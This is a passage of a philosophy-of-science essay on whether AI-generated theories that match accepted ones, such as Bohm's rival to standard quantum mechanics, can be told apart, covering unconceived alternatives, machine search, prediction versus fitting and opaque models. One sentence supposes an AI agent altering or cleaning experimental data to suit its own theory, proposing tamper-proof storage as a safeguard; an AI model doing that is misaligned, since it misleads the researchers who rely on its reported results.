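Cushing also imagined a history in which de Broglie answered Pauli and physicists understood non-locality (influence between distant objects) several decades earlier. They might then have adopted the theory with particles, and would later have had little reason to replace it with the vaguer Copenhagen view. Nikolić (2008), in *Would Bohr be born if Bohm were born before Born?*, reaches a similar conclusion and suspects that many physicists accept the first interpretation they learn. Times Higher Education's *QM doesn't rule OK* reports that Cushing compared theories to technologies, which can dominate by accident without being the best available.

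In *Whatever happened to Bohm?*, Squires suggests that if Bohm's theory had come first, physicists might later have dropped its particle paths after noticing that they could compare the theory with experiments without calculating them.

Both theories were available in 1927, so the standard view did not win simply by arriving first. Its advantage was that it then had no active competitor for 25 years. Cushing's history is good evidence that observations did not force the choice. It is weaker evidence that physicists would have chosen Bohm's theory if events had gone differently, because nobody can rerun history to find out.

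### Non-locality, relativity and extra structure

Physicists have also objected to Bohm's theory for reasons unrelated to its age. One objection, which many people thought was decisive, is that the theory is non-local. Several particles share a single wave function, so the velocity of one can depend on where another is at that moment, however far apart they are.

But in 1964 John Bell proved a theorem about theories that reproduce the quantum predictions. He took it to mean that any such theory must be non-local if its measurements have single, definite results, though some philosophers dispute that reading. Experiments have confirmed the relevant predictions. The objection therefore counts equally against the standard view, in which a measurement in one place can instantly change the state of something far away. Bell found the proof after studying Bohm's theory and wondering whether a better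 one could avoid its non-locality, so Bohm's theory was useful even though it made the same predictions as the standard view.

Relativity is a more serious problem for Bohm's theory. The usual form of the guiding equation requires a single correct answer about which distant events are simultaneous, and in relativity there is none. If the particles follow the Born rule, no experiment can reveal that answer, just as no experiment could reveal Lorentz's state of rest. Loewer replies that nearly every version of quantum mechanics that tries to describe an underlying reality conflicts with relativity in some way. His reply makes the objection less damaging to Bohm in particular, but doesn't remove it.

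Critics, including Harvey Brown in *Comment on Valentini, "De Broglie-Bohm Pilot-Wave Theory"* (2009), also call the particles surplus. Other laws of motion would give the same predictions, so the evidence doesn't determine the particles' paths. Supporters answer that adding particles removes the need for collapse and for a special law for measurements, whereas the standard view makes collapse depend on measurement without defining measurement. *Bohmian Mechanics and the Quantum Revolution* goes further and presents the theory as the natural way to turn Schrödinger's equation into a theory of physical things.

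Leaving relativity aside, Loewer thinks Bohm's theory easily beats the Copenhagen view because it is so much clearer. But Bohm's theory has other competitors, such as the many-worlds interpretation, which also does without collapse. Physicists could weigh all of this the same way whichever theory had come first.

### Other particle distributions

The theories match only if the particles follow the Born rule, which the guiding equation doesn't require. In the table above, the closely bunched particles end up with half the spread that the standard theory predicts. The physicist Antony Valentini thinks the Born rule describes a state of equilibrium, like the even temperature of coffee left standing for hours. On this view, particles in the early universe may have followed a different distribution.

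*Pilot-wave theory and the search for new physics* (Valentini, 2024) lists places where traces might show up, including radiation left over from the early universe, radiation from evaporating black holes, and high-energy collisions. *Beyond the Born rule in quantum gravity* (2022) acknowledges that nobody has seen such an effect in a laboratory. Valentini explains this by saying that the particles mixed long ago, much as two stirred fluids become indistinguishable unless one looks very closely.

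Supporters of Bohm disagree about this. *Hidden Variables in Quantum Mechanics* (2026) reports Aurélien Drezet's objection that Valentini's mathematics cannot establish that the mixing happens. The mixing doesn't always happen, since the bunched particles in the table stay bunched for as long as the wave keeps spreading. Another group argues that the Born rule holds for typical starting conditions of the universe, so we should expect to find it everywhere. Valentini (2019), in *Foundations of statistical mechanics and the status of the Born rule*, calls that reasoning circular and says experiments should settle the matter.

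Such experiments could favour Bohm's theory but could hardly refute it. A clear departure of the predicted kind from the Born rule would be strong evidence against the standard view. If nobody finds one, a supporter can say that the particles mixed too early to leave a trace.

### Evidence or convenience

If Bohm's theory had become the accepted one, in the same world and with the same experimental results, some reasons for keeping the current theory might have favored Bohm's instead. Such reasons can't be evidence about electrons. This comparison helps in judging three common reasons for keeping an older theory: its record of surviving tests, its fit with the rest of science, and the effort of replacing it.

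A theory's record of successful predictions is evidence for it, but a rival that makes the same predictions has passed the same tests. The older theory keeps an advantage only where nobody has worked out what the newer one predicts. A general proof shows that Bohm's theory matches standard quantum mechanics for every measurement recorded in positions, so it shares the standard theory's record outside relativity. An AI's theory may have no such proof. If physicists have tested the accepted theory in 1,000 kinds of experiment but have calculated the AI theory's predictions for only 50 of them, the accepted theory has passed 950 tests that its rival has not yet faced. Calculating the other 950 predictions would either remove that advantage or refute the rival, without new experiments.

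A theory's fit with the rest of science is evidence for it if the rest has independent support and did not grow out of the accepted theory. Relativity has passed many tests and is older than either version of quantum mechanics, so its conflict with Bohm's theory deserves some weight. A rival's poor fit with concepts that scientists had developed only to apply the accepted theory would deserve much less.

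The difficulty of replacing an accepted theory is a good reason to go on using and teaching it, but not evidence that it is true. Mabrok (2026), in *The Non-Optimality of Scientific Knowledge*, describes how such difficulties build up. Chemists' textbooks and software, for example, rely on the idea of bonds between atoms, although quantum mechanics describes a continuous spread of electrons. Many journals expect a particular kind of statistical test, so a researcher who prefers another method has trouble publishing. Easier retraining would make a theory easier to replace without changing how likely it is to be true.

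Quine thought that when evidence conflicts with people's beliefs, they make as few changes as possible, and make them to their least central beliefs. According to *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, he regarded this as a psychological tendency and described the qualities people look for in a revision as practical. That seems right for any preference for the accepted theory that remains after we have separately counted its record and its fit with other evidence.

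Coming first could be indirect evidence that a theory is true if scientists tended to think of true theories before false ones, but the history of science gives little support for that.

### Theories nobody had thought of

Kyle Stanford argues from this history that there are probably unconceived alternatives to our best current theories. The evidence that people once had for Aristotle's account of motion also supported Descartes's, Newton's and today's theories. Aristotle's followers never considered Newton's theory because nobody had thought of it. Stanford finds the same pattern in many fields. His argument requires only that, whenever scientists decide what to believe, the evidence they have supports at least one unknown theory about as well as the accepted one, even if later evidence could distinguish between them.

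Stanford admits that past cases can't prove this. Spelda and Stritecky's *What Can Artificial Intelligence Do for Scientific Realism?* summarises the main objections to his argument. Moti Mizrahi thinks such arguments pick convenient examples from history. P. D. Magnus argues that unconceived alternatives threaten only theories that scientists accept by ruling out the others they know, and that science relies on this method less than Stanford supposes.

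Anjan Chakravartty and Juha Saatsi instead accept that much of a theory may be wrong, and advise believing only the parts most closely tied to its success, which later theories should preserve. Einstein's theory, for instance, replaced Newton's gravitational force with curved spacetime but kept the inverse-square law as a very good approximation. But the parts that last are much easier to identify after a replacement has arrived.

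An AI system that produces a worked-out rival turns an unconceived alternative into a known one. How much this should lower confidence in the accepted theory depends on how much room people had left for theories nobody had thought of. Suppose two physicists see the rival and both judge it exactly as plausible as the accepted theory:

| | Accepted theory | AI's rival | Theories nobody has thought of |
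|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious physicist, before | 40% | – | 60% |
| Cautious physicist, after | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Confident physicist, before | 98% | – | 2% |
| Confident physicist, after | 49% | 49% | 2% |

The confident physicist loses half their confidence in the accepted theory, while the cautious physicist loses none, because only the cautious physicist had already allowed for something like the rival.

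### What a machine search can show

Spelda and Stritecky argue that machine search can also make accepted theories more secure, and so support scientific realism, the view that successful theories are approximately true even about things nobody can observe. They set aside theories that agree on every possible observation and consider those that fit the present evidence but predict different things in future. Their proposal uses a pair of neural networks that train against each other:

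1. The generator turns random numbers into artificial data.
2. The discriminator receives a mixture of real and artificial data and estimates which is which.
3. Training improves both networks until, ideally, the discriminator can no longer tell the difference.

The generator should then produce realistic cases that are missing from the original data, including some that people would not have imagined. Scientists can check whether their theory allows for these cases and revise it if it doesn't. Later surprises should then be less likely to favour an unknown rival over a theory tested this way.

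Cosmologists already use such networks to make artificial maps of the universe, and one network produces maps of hydrogen about 100,000 times faster than an ordinary simulation. But the networks in these examples learned from simulations based on accepted physics, so their output mostly shows more of what accepted physics allows. They also produce phenomena rather than theories, so someone still has to think of a rival theory. Spelda and Stritecky acknowledge that the networks often miss whole groups of cases, and that scientists have to check whether the results are realistic.

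Searching directly for rival theories would be a better answer to Stanford. If the search finds none, the accepted theory becomes more secure, and how much more depends on how likely the search was to find a rival if one existed. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that an equally good rival exists. If a search that would find such a rival 90 per cent of the time finds none, the chance falls to about 9 per cent. If the search would find it only 30 per cent of the time, the chance falls to about 41 per cent.

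The value of a failed search therefore depends on whether AI systems look where people don't. Mabrok thinks people have looked in too few places. He compares science to a walker who always steps downhill and so ends up in the nearest valley, even if there is a deeper one elsewhere. Since 1910, for example, the standard theory of how wings produce lift has required a wing with a sharp rear edge. In 2022 Haithem Taha and a colleague published a theory that also covers wings without one. They derived it from a 19th-century principle of mechanics that the pioneers of flight could have used.

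That is a good example of an alternative people overlooked for a century. Mabrok's wider claim, that scientific knowledge as a whole is stuck in such a valley, is harder to support. He defines a theory's depth as a combination of its errors, its obscurity and the difficulty of calculating with it, so a "better" theory might be easier to use but no more accurate. Nobody knows how to measure this combination, or whether a deeper valley exists.

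AI systems may also be stuck in the accepted frameworks, because they learn from what people have written. Mabrok replies that these writings include many abandoned ideas, which a machine could connect with current problems, and that a machine has no career to protect. But he warns that AI could make the accepted frameworks so productive that nobody bothers to leave them.

Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *The Alien Space of Science*, found that language models tend to stay close to familiar ideas. When they asked Claude Opus 4.7 for 300 research ideas in separate requests, the ideas had only as much variety as about 57 completely different ones. They then built a system to search for research directions that make sense but that existing researchers are unlikely to propose, which they call the alien space of science.

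Researchers broke 16,068 papers on language models down into 273 recurring ideas. They trained one network to score how well a set of ideas fits together in a single paper, and another to score how close the set is to any research group's past work. The system scored every possible combination of three ideas and chose 300 that fit together well but were far from any group's past work. These were about as varied as 225 completely different combinations. In a small blind test, human reviewers gave the system's ideas the same average rating as Claude's.

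As a further check, Artiles and colleagues rebuilt the system using only papers from before 2025 and had it rank 1,143,135 combinations. They then looked for combinations that appeared in papers from 2025.

| Top 10,000 combinations, chosen by | All 2025 combinations found | Found that were new in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 21 | 12 |
| Fit alone | 762 | 29 |
| Fit, with some weight on being unlikely | 453 | 40 |

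The system is clearly better than chance at finding combinations that researchers will soon try. That is an awkward test of whether it can find ideas they would miss, since those ideas would not appear in the next year's papers. The results also concern research topics, not theories shown to be true. The system can only recombine ideas already in the literature, so a version trained on 19th-century physics could not have introduced the wave function.

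Running many AI systems can make up for weak searches, but it helps less if the systems tend to miss the same theories. If ten independent searches each had a 30 per cent chance of finding a rival if one existed, and all of them failed, the chance that one exists would fall from 50 per cent to about 3 per cent. *The Paradox of Collective Certainty in Science* (2024) points out that AI for science relies increasingly on one family of neural networks. If all ten systems always succeeded or failed together, the chance would fall only to about 41 per cent, the same as after a single search.

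## Does it matter that a machine made it, or that people cannot follow it?

Whether a theory is true doesn't depend on whether a person or a machine wrote it. In *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI*, Hadari and Koberda (2026) imagine two identical mathematics papers, one written without AI and the other entirely by AI. They think the papers differ in what a reader can infer about the author, because a paper used to be a sign that somebody had understood its subject.

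A scientific theory doesn't come with a proof that it is true, so people judge it largely by its success. How someone arrived at the theory can affect how strongly that success supports it. Whether an AI system deserves credit for a discovery is a separate question. Duede and Friedman (2025) argue in *Epistemic Gaps and the Attribution of (AI) Discovery* that a system can deserve credit even without humanlike understanding, but crediting it for theories that turned out to be true doesn't help decide which theories are true.

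### Success as a sign of truth

The best-known argument that a theory's success is evidence that it is true is the no-miracles argument for scientific realism. Hilary Putnam called realism "the only philosophy that doesn't make the success of science a miracle" (quoted in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, 2025). If electrons did not exist, for example, it would be an astonishing coincidence that so many predictions based on them came true.

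In *Does the no miracles argument apply to AI?*, Rowbottom, Peden and Curtis-Trudel (2024) explain why this reasoning fails for a single theory. Suppose true theories succeed 90 per cent of the time and false ones only 10 per cent. A successful theory may still be false, because false theories may far outnumber true ones. The philosophers Richard Dawid and Stephan Hartmann repaired the argument by considering the share of theories in a whole field that succeed.

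| Out of 1,000 theories | If 10 are true | If 250 are true |
|---|---|---|
| True and successful | 9 | 225 |
| False and successful | 99 | 75 |
| Share of all theories that succeed | 11% | 30% |
| Share of successful theories that are true | 8% | 75% |

Nobody can count the true theories directly, but scientists can estimate how many theories succeed. If 30 per cent succeed, and the assumptions about how often true and false theories succeed are right, three quarters of the successful ones are true. Critics of realism would dispute the assumption that false theories rarely succeed. One of their examples is Le Verrier's prediction of Neptune, which relied partly on a supposed law about the spacing of the planets that is not even approximately true in general.

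Rowbottom and colleagues argue that if the repaired argument is sound, a version of it applies to AI. Their main example is AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shape of a protein from its sequence of amino acids. In the system's first major competition, its median error for a protein's backbone was about one ångström (a ten-billionth of a metre), compared with 2.8 for the runner-up. They think such accuracy would be very surprising if nothing inside the system accurately represented proteins.

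A network contains no sentences that could be true or false, so the AI version replaces "approximately true" with "accurate", a word that also applies to things that aren't sentences, such as maps. Some philosophers object that only people can use one thing to represent another, because representing requires an intention. Rowbottom and colleagues reply that, on the leading scientific accounts of the mind, brains form representations without anyone intending them to, and a network could do the same.

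AlphaFold's training kept whatever worked, but that can't be the whole explanation of its success, because the same model would predict protein structures just as well if it had come into existence by accident. The philosopher Jarrett Leplin made a similar argument about scientific theories by comparing them to tennis players. Strict qualifying rounds explain why the Wimbledon finalists are all great players, but not what makes any one of them great. On this argument, a theory's success is equally good evidence whether a person or a machine produced it.

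Rowbottom and colleagues do not claim that either version of the argument is sound, and someone who finds the conclusion about AI absurd could take it as a reason to reject the original. Even if the AI version were sound, it would show only that a successful system accurately represents whatever its task requires, which may not include the underlying law. Vafa's planetary network, for example, needed only the positions of the planets, not the force acting on them.

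### When both theories succeed

The no-miracles argument assumes that a false theory would probably fail. It loses most of its force when an incompatible rival makes the same predictions as the accepted theory, because if the rival is true, the accepted theory is false but will succeed anyway.

Suppose the accepted theory and an AI's theory each start with a 25 per cent chance of being true, and they can't both be true. Their shared predictions have a 90 per cent chance of succeeding if either theory is true and a 10 per cent chance if neither is.

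| | Accepted theory true | AI's theory true | Neither true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the success | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| Chance of the success | 90% | 90% | 10% |
| After the success | 45% | 45% | 10% |

Success makes it much more likely that one of the two is true, but it gives no reason to prefer one over the other. Defenders of the argument have long known this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018), Alan Musgrave applied the argument only where no competing theory has a comparable record, and Mario Alai accepts that it can't settle a dispute between theories that both have the right kind of success. Leplin required that, when the successful theory first predicted a result, no other theory gave a reason to expect it. Critics replied that this favours whichever theory came first, and that a later rival is just as much of a threat.

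The argument may still support whatever the two theories have in common. Tycho and Copernicus both had the planets circling the Sun, and that part survived when astronomers used observations of the stars to decide between their systems. Standard quantum mechanics and Bohm's version share Schrödinger's equation, so a realist has better grounds for believing in that equation than in Bohm's particle paths or in the collapse of the wave function.

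### Prediction and fitting

Many philosophers think that a theory gains more support from a fact it predicted than from a fact its author designed it to fit. In this debate, a theory can "predict" a fact that was already known. Astronomers knew about the drift in Mercury's orbit long before Einstein, but his theory is usually said to have predicted it, because he did not build the theory around it.

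A thought experiment by the philosopher Patrick Maher shows the appeal of this view. One person watches 99 tosses of a coin, writes down the results and predicts that the next toss will be heads. Another person writes down all 100 results in advance, and the first 99 turn out to be right. The two lists are the same, but most people would trust only the second person about the last toss, because getting 99 tosses right by luck is extremely unlikely.

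Roger White explains the difference by comparing a theorist to an archer, whose hits are evidence of good aim. If a theory fits a fact that the theorist did not design it to fit, that is a sign that the theorist's methods tend to lead to true theories. If the theorist designed it to fit, it would have fit whether or not the methods were good.

John Maynard Keynes thought the special value of prediction was "altogether imaginary". In his view, people who propose a theory before seeing the data usually have other reasons to believe it, and those reasons make it more credible. He thought a mere guess gained no support from being made before the data were seen.

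Machine search makes Keynes's warning more pressing. Suppose a program writes down all 1,048,576 possible sequences of 20 coin tosses. After the 20 tosses, it deletes every wrong sequence and prints the one that remains. That sequence existed before the first toss and got all 20 right, but it has only an even chance of predicting the next toss. Anyone who saw just the surviving sequence would badly overrate it. Human researchers can make the same mistake. The philosopher Deborah Mayo discusses a study that compared many childhood experiences, such as weaning and toilet training, with many later traits, such as nail-biting. With so many pairs, some were likely to be correlated by chance.

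The remedy is to test the surviving theory on data not used in the search. If a million worthless formulas each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing a first set of tests, about 1,000 will pass. If they have the same chance of passing a second, independent set, about one will pass both. But if the program uses the second set of results to search further, those results become part of the fitting too.

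In *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, Hitchcock and Sober compare two imaginary theorists. Penny builds a theory from part of the data and correctly predicts the rest, while Annie builds hers from all of it. If we don't know what the theories are, Penny's success is some evidence that she did not overfit, meaning fit the errors in her data, and we have no such evidence about Annie. But if we can inspect both theories and calculate how well each balances simplicity against fit, it no longer matters how they arose. So a theory's history is a substitute for information about the theory itself. It can help us choose between an AI's theory and ours when they may differ on future tests but, like Akaike's score, it can't help if the two will always agree.

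John Worrall offers a way to apply the distinction without knowing the history. He asks which facts are needed to set a theory's adjustable numbers. The wave theory of light doesn't specify the wavelength of the yellow light from a sodium lamp. Physicists can calculate it from the stripes the light makes after passing through two slits, so those stripes give the theory little support. Once they have the wavelength, the theory predicts the pattern from a single slit without further adjustment, and that pattern does support it. A physicist could ask the same question about an AI's theory, even without a record of the search.

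Trained networks are harder to assess in this way because training adjusts millions of numbers at once. In *Do Machine Learning Models Predict?*, Pizzochero and Ratti (2026) argue that most of the networks' correct answers are closer to fitting than to prediction, even on new inputs. They trained a network to recognise breast cancer in images of lymph tissue from one Dutch hospital, then tested it on 34,904 images from another hospital that prepares its slides differently. When shown one cancerous and one healthy image, the network scored the cancerous one higher 94 per cent of the time, only slightly less often than with new images from the first hospital.

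The network was not trained on any images from the second hospital, but most of those images contained patterns it had already learned. Pizzochero and Ratti used the network's internal representation to measure how far each new image was from the most similar training images, on a scale from 0 to 1. For images the network got right, the median distance to the ten nearest training images was only 0.11. They found similarly small distances for a much larger network that fills in missing parts of proteins, even though the proteins had entered the database about five years after the network's training data ended.

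One could object that, by this standard, Einstein's prediction that the Sun bends starlight was also partly a matter of fitting data, because gravity had left patterns in the data he already had. Pizzochero and Ratti reply that Einstein's theory also rested on general principles that did not come from those data, whereas almost everything in a network's answer comes from its data. If that is the right distinction, it depends on how a theory is built rather than who built it, so a theory that an AI system derived from a few stated principles would belong in the same category as Einstein's.

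Dellsén argues in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction* that fitting a theory to existing data has one advantage over prediction, because the theorist can't have altered the data to suit the theory. Someone who has already announced a prediction has a motive to do so. This is relevant when a single AI agent proposes a theory, runs the experiment and cleans the results. Storing the original measurements where the agent can't alter them would remove the problem.

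### Agreement between machines

When a language model endorses an accepted theory or ranks it above a rival, that is weak evidence for the theory, because the model was trained on papers and textbooks that accept it. It would probably endorse whatever those texts endorsed. A model trained on the physics of 1890 would most likely have endorsed the claim that light travels through an ether. When a model departs from the textbooks, its answer is harder to dismiss as repetition, but it could be a mistake.

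Systems that learned separately from each other, and from us, would be more informative. Hadari and Koberda propose creating many isolated communities of AI systems, letting each develop its own mathematics, and looking for concepts that keep reappearing. They suggest starting small, with communities that study simple networks of points and lines, and they think the method could extend to physics. If a concept recurred, researchers would have to rule out several uninteresting explanations:

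- The systems may have learned it from the same texts. Telling a trained model to ignore what it knows is not enough, so researchers would have to train new models on material from before the concept existed.
- The systems may share a design that favours it. Planetary networks that receive 100 past positions lean towards Kepler's ellipses, so a thousand of them might agree on ellipses only because their designers chose that number.
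- The systems may agree on less than it seems. The MASS networks, for instance, mainly agreed on accelerations, which any accurate network must get right.

Researchers would also need to recognise the same concept when it is expressed in unfamiliar terms. Hadari and Koberda warn that failing to find a translation doesn't prove that two concepts differ, and that whoever compares them, human or machine, brings their own concepts to the comparison.

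Suppose that systems with different designs, trained only on measurements, all arrive at the accepted theory rather than its rival. This would be good evidence that the theory was not accepted because of a historical accident, which is what Cushing suspected had happened with standard quantum mechanics. It would be much weaker evidence that the theory is true. As with the crosses between hybrid peas, the data could have been the same if the rival were true, and the systems would then still have arrived at the accepted theory.

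Their agreement could count for more if they had a record of good aim, in White's sense. Researchers could train systems on the evidence from past ties, such as the one between Tycho and Copernicus before 1729, and check how often they favour the theory that later won. If they favoured the winner four times as often as the loser, their choice in a new tie of the same kind would multiply the odds of the favoured theory by four. Researchers cannot build such a record for empirically equivalent theories, because no later evidence shows which of them was right.

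### What it takes to follow a theory

People may be unable to follow an AI's theory even when they know where it came from. *A Moonshot for AI Oracles in the Sciences* (Kaiser, Wu and colleagues, 2024) quotes the philosopher Henk de Regt's widely used criterion, under which a theory T is intelligible if scientists "can recognize qualitatively characteristic consequences of T without performing exact calculations".

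The accepted theory of a weight on a spring passes easily, because people can see at a glance from its formula for the rate of swing, ω² = k/m, that a stiffer spring swings faster and a heavier weight swings more slowly. The planetary network fails because someone has to run it to find out what it predicts for a planet that starts twice as far from its star.

A theory can also be hard to understand when it is fully written out. One MASS network's formula for a weight on a spring had about 42 significant terms, and few people could tell from them how the weight would move. But a theory that one generation can't follow may be easy for the next. Many of Newton's contemporaries found it unintelligible that the Sun could pull on the Earth across empty space, but later physicists grew up with the idea and reasoned with it comfortably. The intelligibility of a theory therefore depends on what its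 readers have learned as well as on the theory itself.

### Three attitudes to opaque systems

Some scientists treat a system that predicts well but that nobody understands as an oracle, using its predictions without asking how it works. This is one of three attitudes to such systems that Kaiser and colleagues describe. People treat ordinary software this way all the time. A program can multiply the whole numbers up to 10 in several ways, and someone who only needs the product has no reason to care which one it uses. The philosopher Emily Sullivan argues that the problem with scientific networks is a lack of evidence connecting what they have learned to the process in the world, rather than their internal complexity itself. AlphaFold, for example, predicts the final shape of a protein but not the steps by which it folds.

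An oracle is most useful where people can check its answers. *How deep learning can justify pursuit, and why it matters* (Curtis-Trudel, Roe and Voudouris, 2025) treats AlphaFold's predictions mainly as plausible hypotheses that help biologists decide which experiments to run. A hypothesis needs less support to be worth testing than to be worth believing. But the paper also warns that when hypotheses become easy to produce, scientists may overestimate how many are worth pursuing.

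Other scientists try to explain the oracle by restricting a network's design so that people can read it, or by examining the network after training with tools such as linear probes. As with the inductive bias probe, the result describes the network rather than the world.

Kaiser and colleagues prefer to replace the oracle with a system that produces readable mathematical theories. The system itself could remain opaque, since readers can judge its theories without seeing how it works, just as they judge a scientist's theory without measurements of the scientist's brain activity. But a readable replacement is a new theory and has to be tested in its own right. For example, the force laws that symbolic regression extracted from the planetary network were short enough to read but physically absurd.

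The attitude scientists take affects how they can compare an AI's theory with the accepted one. If they treat the AI as an unexplained oracle, they can compare only its predictions, which doesn't help when those match. To judge whether one theory can be translated into the other, or which is simpler or unifies more, a person or another program must be able to read the AI's theory.

### Understanding and truth

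Philosophers disagree about whether a theory that nobody can follow is worse as science. On one view, science aims at understanding as well as prediction, so an unintelligible theory fails to meet one of its aims. The mathematician William Thurston held a similar view of mathematics, and a recent proof illustrates it. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge announced that he and Anthropic's Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof took some 17 million lines of computer-checkable code, and two organisations certified the next day that it proved the standard statement of the hypothesis. Mathematicians then knew that the hypothesis was true, but Hadari and Koberda note that explaining why the argument works, and which of its ideas matter, was a further task.

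On the other view, whether people can understand a theory depends on human minds and doesn't indicate whether the theory is true. In quantum mechanics, for example, many physicists found Schrödinger's waves easier to think with than Heisenberg's matrices, yet the later versions of the two are equivalent, so they are either both true or both false. Since formulations of the same theory can differ in how easy they are to follow, that ease can't show that the theory is true.

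Even if the most successful theories in history have been ones that people could understand, that doesn't show that unintelligible theories do worse. Until recently people had to invent every theory themselves, and they could hardly invent one they were unable to think with, so the record contains almost no unintelligible theories for comparison.

The two views are compatible. People who want to understand the world have good reason to prefer a readable theory for teaching and further research, and to keep looking for one when the best predictor is opaque. But wanting to understand isn't a reason to think the readable theory is more likely to be true than an opaque rival with the same predictions.

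### The practical costs of opacity

Opacity can still affect how far people should trust a theory, because it makes errors harder to find. A physicist or a machine can check a derivation line by line, as GPT-6 Astra did with the human solutions in *TheoPhysEval*. The steps don't have to be intuitive to people, as long as someone or something can inspect them. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis can be checked this way despite its length. A trained network has no such steps to check, so people learn of its errors mostly when a prediction fails.

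Inspecting a scientific theory's steps can expose contradictions, hidden assumptions and mistakes in calculation. It can't establish that the theory's assumptions are true, so it is weaker than checking a proof, which establishes the theorem. If two theories have passed the same experiments but only one has survived years of this kind of checking, that one deserves more trust. The extra trust comes from the checks, not from people's ability to follow the theory, so the other theory could come to deserve it too if someone made its steps available to check.

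Opacity also makes it harder to state where a theory stops working. The usual formula for the period of a pendulum, 2π√(L/g), depends only on the pendulum's length L and the strength of gravity g. To derive it, physicists replace the sine of the angle of swing with the angle itself, which is nearly correct for small angles. Anyone who reads the derivation can see that the formula becomes inaccurate for wide swings and can calculate the error. The true period is 0.2 per cent longer than the formula gives when the pendulum swings 10 degrees to each side, and 18 per cent longer at 90 degrees.

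Readable theories don't reveal all their limits. Nobody could have worked out from Newton's *Principia* that its mechanics fails near the speed of light. But the pendulum's derivation at least shows which assumption to worry about. A network trained on swings of up to 10 degrees might do well or very badly at 90 degrees, and a reader has no obvious way to tell which by looking at its weights.

The distance that Pizzochero and Ratti measured is a partial substitute. The cancer network's wrong answers were typically further from its training data than its right ones, with a median distance of 0.19 against 0.11. Even when it was right, the probability it assigned to its answer tended to fall as the distance grew. But the distances for right and wrong answers overlap. A rule that rejected every answer beyond 0.19 would catch only half of the errors and would also reject more than a tenth of the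 correct answers.

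## What should one believe and do if nothing separates them?

Sometimes an AI-generated theory passes every check, and nothing decides between it and the existing theory. Suppose that de Broglie and Bohm had never worked on quantum mechanics, and that an AI system proposed their theory today. Physicists would find that it does not translate into the standard theory and that no feasible experiment separates the two. They might also find that one theory is clearer and the other fits better with relativity. They would still have to decide what to believe about electrons, which theory to work on, and how to act if two such theories ever supported different actions.

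### Suspending judgement

The most cautious response is to suspend judgement on the points where the theories disagree, because believing either of two contradictory claims is arbitrary if the evidence supports them equally well. Physicists would have no opinion on whether an electron has a position before anyone measures it, or on whether measurement makes the wave function collapse. They would still believe what both theories predict about detectors.

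Similar ties occur in real research. *Navigating permanent underdetermination in dark energy and inflationary cosmology* (2025) examines cosmological theories whose predictions differ, but by arbitrarily small amounts. It notes that most physicists favour some form of scientific realism, so many of them would probably be uncomfortable having no opinion.

Suspending judgement makes sense only if the theories have equal support, and matching predictions do not guarantee that. Worrall (2009), in *Underdetermination, realism and empirical equivalence*, points out that anyone can construct a rival that fits the existing data, but this gives no reason to think the data support it equally well. The rival that adds a term to y = 2x is an example.

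A worked-out rival theory casts doubt only on the claims it contradicts, so the doubt doesn't spread to everything else. Bohm's theory gives physicists a reason to doubt that the wave function collapses, but not that electrons have a negative charge, because they have one in Bohm's theory too.

### Accepting a theory without believing it

Van Fraassen's position, constructive empiricism, applies even when a theory has no known rival. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Realism and Antirealism* explains it in terms of empirical adequacy. A theory is empirically adequate if all its claims about actual observable things and events, including those that nobody ever observes, are true. To accept a theory is to believe that it is empirically adequate and to commit to using it in research and explanation. Acceptance doesn't require believing the theory's claims about things that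 nobody could observe. One physicist could therefore accept the standard theory and another Bohm's without contradicting each other.

This position is less risky than realism. A true theory must be empirically adequate, but an adequate theory may be false, so a theory is at least as likely to be adequate as to be true. In the earlier example, two theories each had a 45 per cent chance of being true after their shared success. If they are empirically equivalent, both are adequate whenever either is true, so each has at least a 90 per cent chance of being adequate. Someone who believes only that they are adequate can still use all their predictions.

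Critics object to van Fraassen's line between observable and unobservable things. He counts Jupiter's moons as observable because a person could travel close enough to see them, but not electrons, because nobody could ever see one. The critics ask why physicists should not infer electrons from the tracks they leave in a cloud chamber, since people readily infer mice in a house from the signs that mice leave. Belief in a theory's empirical adequacy also goes far beyond the evidence, since it covers distant galaxies and future events, so anyone who holds it needs a reason for stopping at what humans can see.

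A constructive empiricist also can't stay neutral between theories that match only on the available tests. The law y = 2x and its rival disagree at x = 4. If x ever equals 4 and a person could observe the difference, at most one of the laws is adequate, even if nobody observes it.

### Believing the mathematics

In 1989 John Worrall proposed a position between van Fraassen's and full realism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Realism* (2007) describes how he tried to reconcile two facts. The success of science suggests that its theories are at least partly right, but scientists have repeatedly discarded the entities that successful theories described. Worrall's answer, structural realism, is to believe the mathematical relations in a theory and not its account of what stands in those relations. (He calls these relations the theory's "structure", which is narrower than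 the sense used so far, since it leaves out the entities.)

His main example is the theory of light. In the early 19th century Augustin-Jean Fresnel treated light as a vibration in an elastic solid ether and worked out how much of it a surface reflects. For light that strikes glass head-on, the fraction is

((n − 1) / (n + 1))²

where n is the factor by which the glass slows light. If n is 1.5, the fraction is (0.5/2.5)² = 0.04, so the glass reflects 4 per cent of the light. James Clerk Maxwell's later theory describes light as a wave in the electromagnetic field and gives the same formula. Fresnel was wrong about what vibrates, but his equations survived.

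Structural realism applies easily to an AI's theory that has the same equations as ours but different entities. If an AI system had proposed Maxwell's field to physicists who believed in Fresnel's solid ether, a structural realist could have believed the two theories' shared formula for reflection without deciding what light is made of.

Structural realism's advice to believe the mathematics doesn't settle the choice when the equations differ too. Bohm's theory adds a guiding equation to standard quantum mechanics and drops its collapse rule, so a physicist still has to decide which mathematics to believe. Worrall's test of survival doesn't help either, because it compares an old theory with its successor, and neither of these theories has succeeded the other.

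*Is Structural Underdetermination Possible?* (Lyre 2009) considers special cases from modern physics and concludes that we can't rule out ties of this kind, although Lyre doubts that underdetermination is such a serious threat to realism. According to *On Structuralism’s Multiple Paths through Spacetime Theories*, van Fraassen and Michael Friedman think their own non-realist forms of structuralism have an advantage because different structures can fit the same evidence. Someone who asks only that the mathematics fit the observations doesn't have to choose between those structures. The essay defends a liberal form of structural realism against their views.

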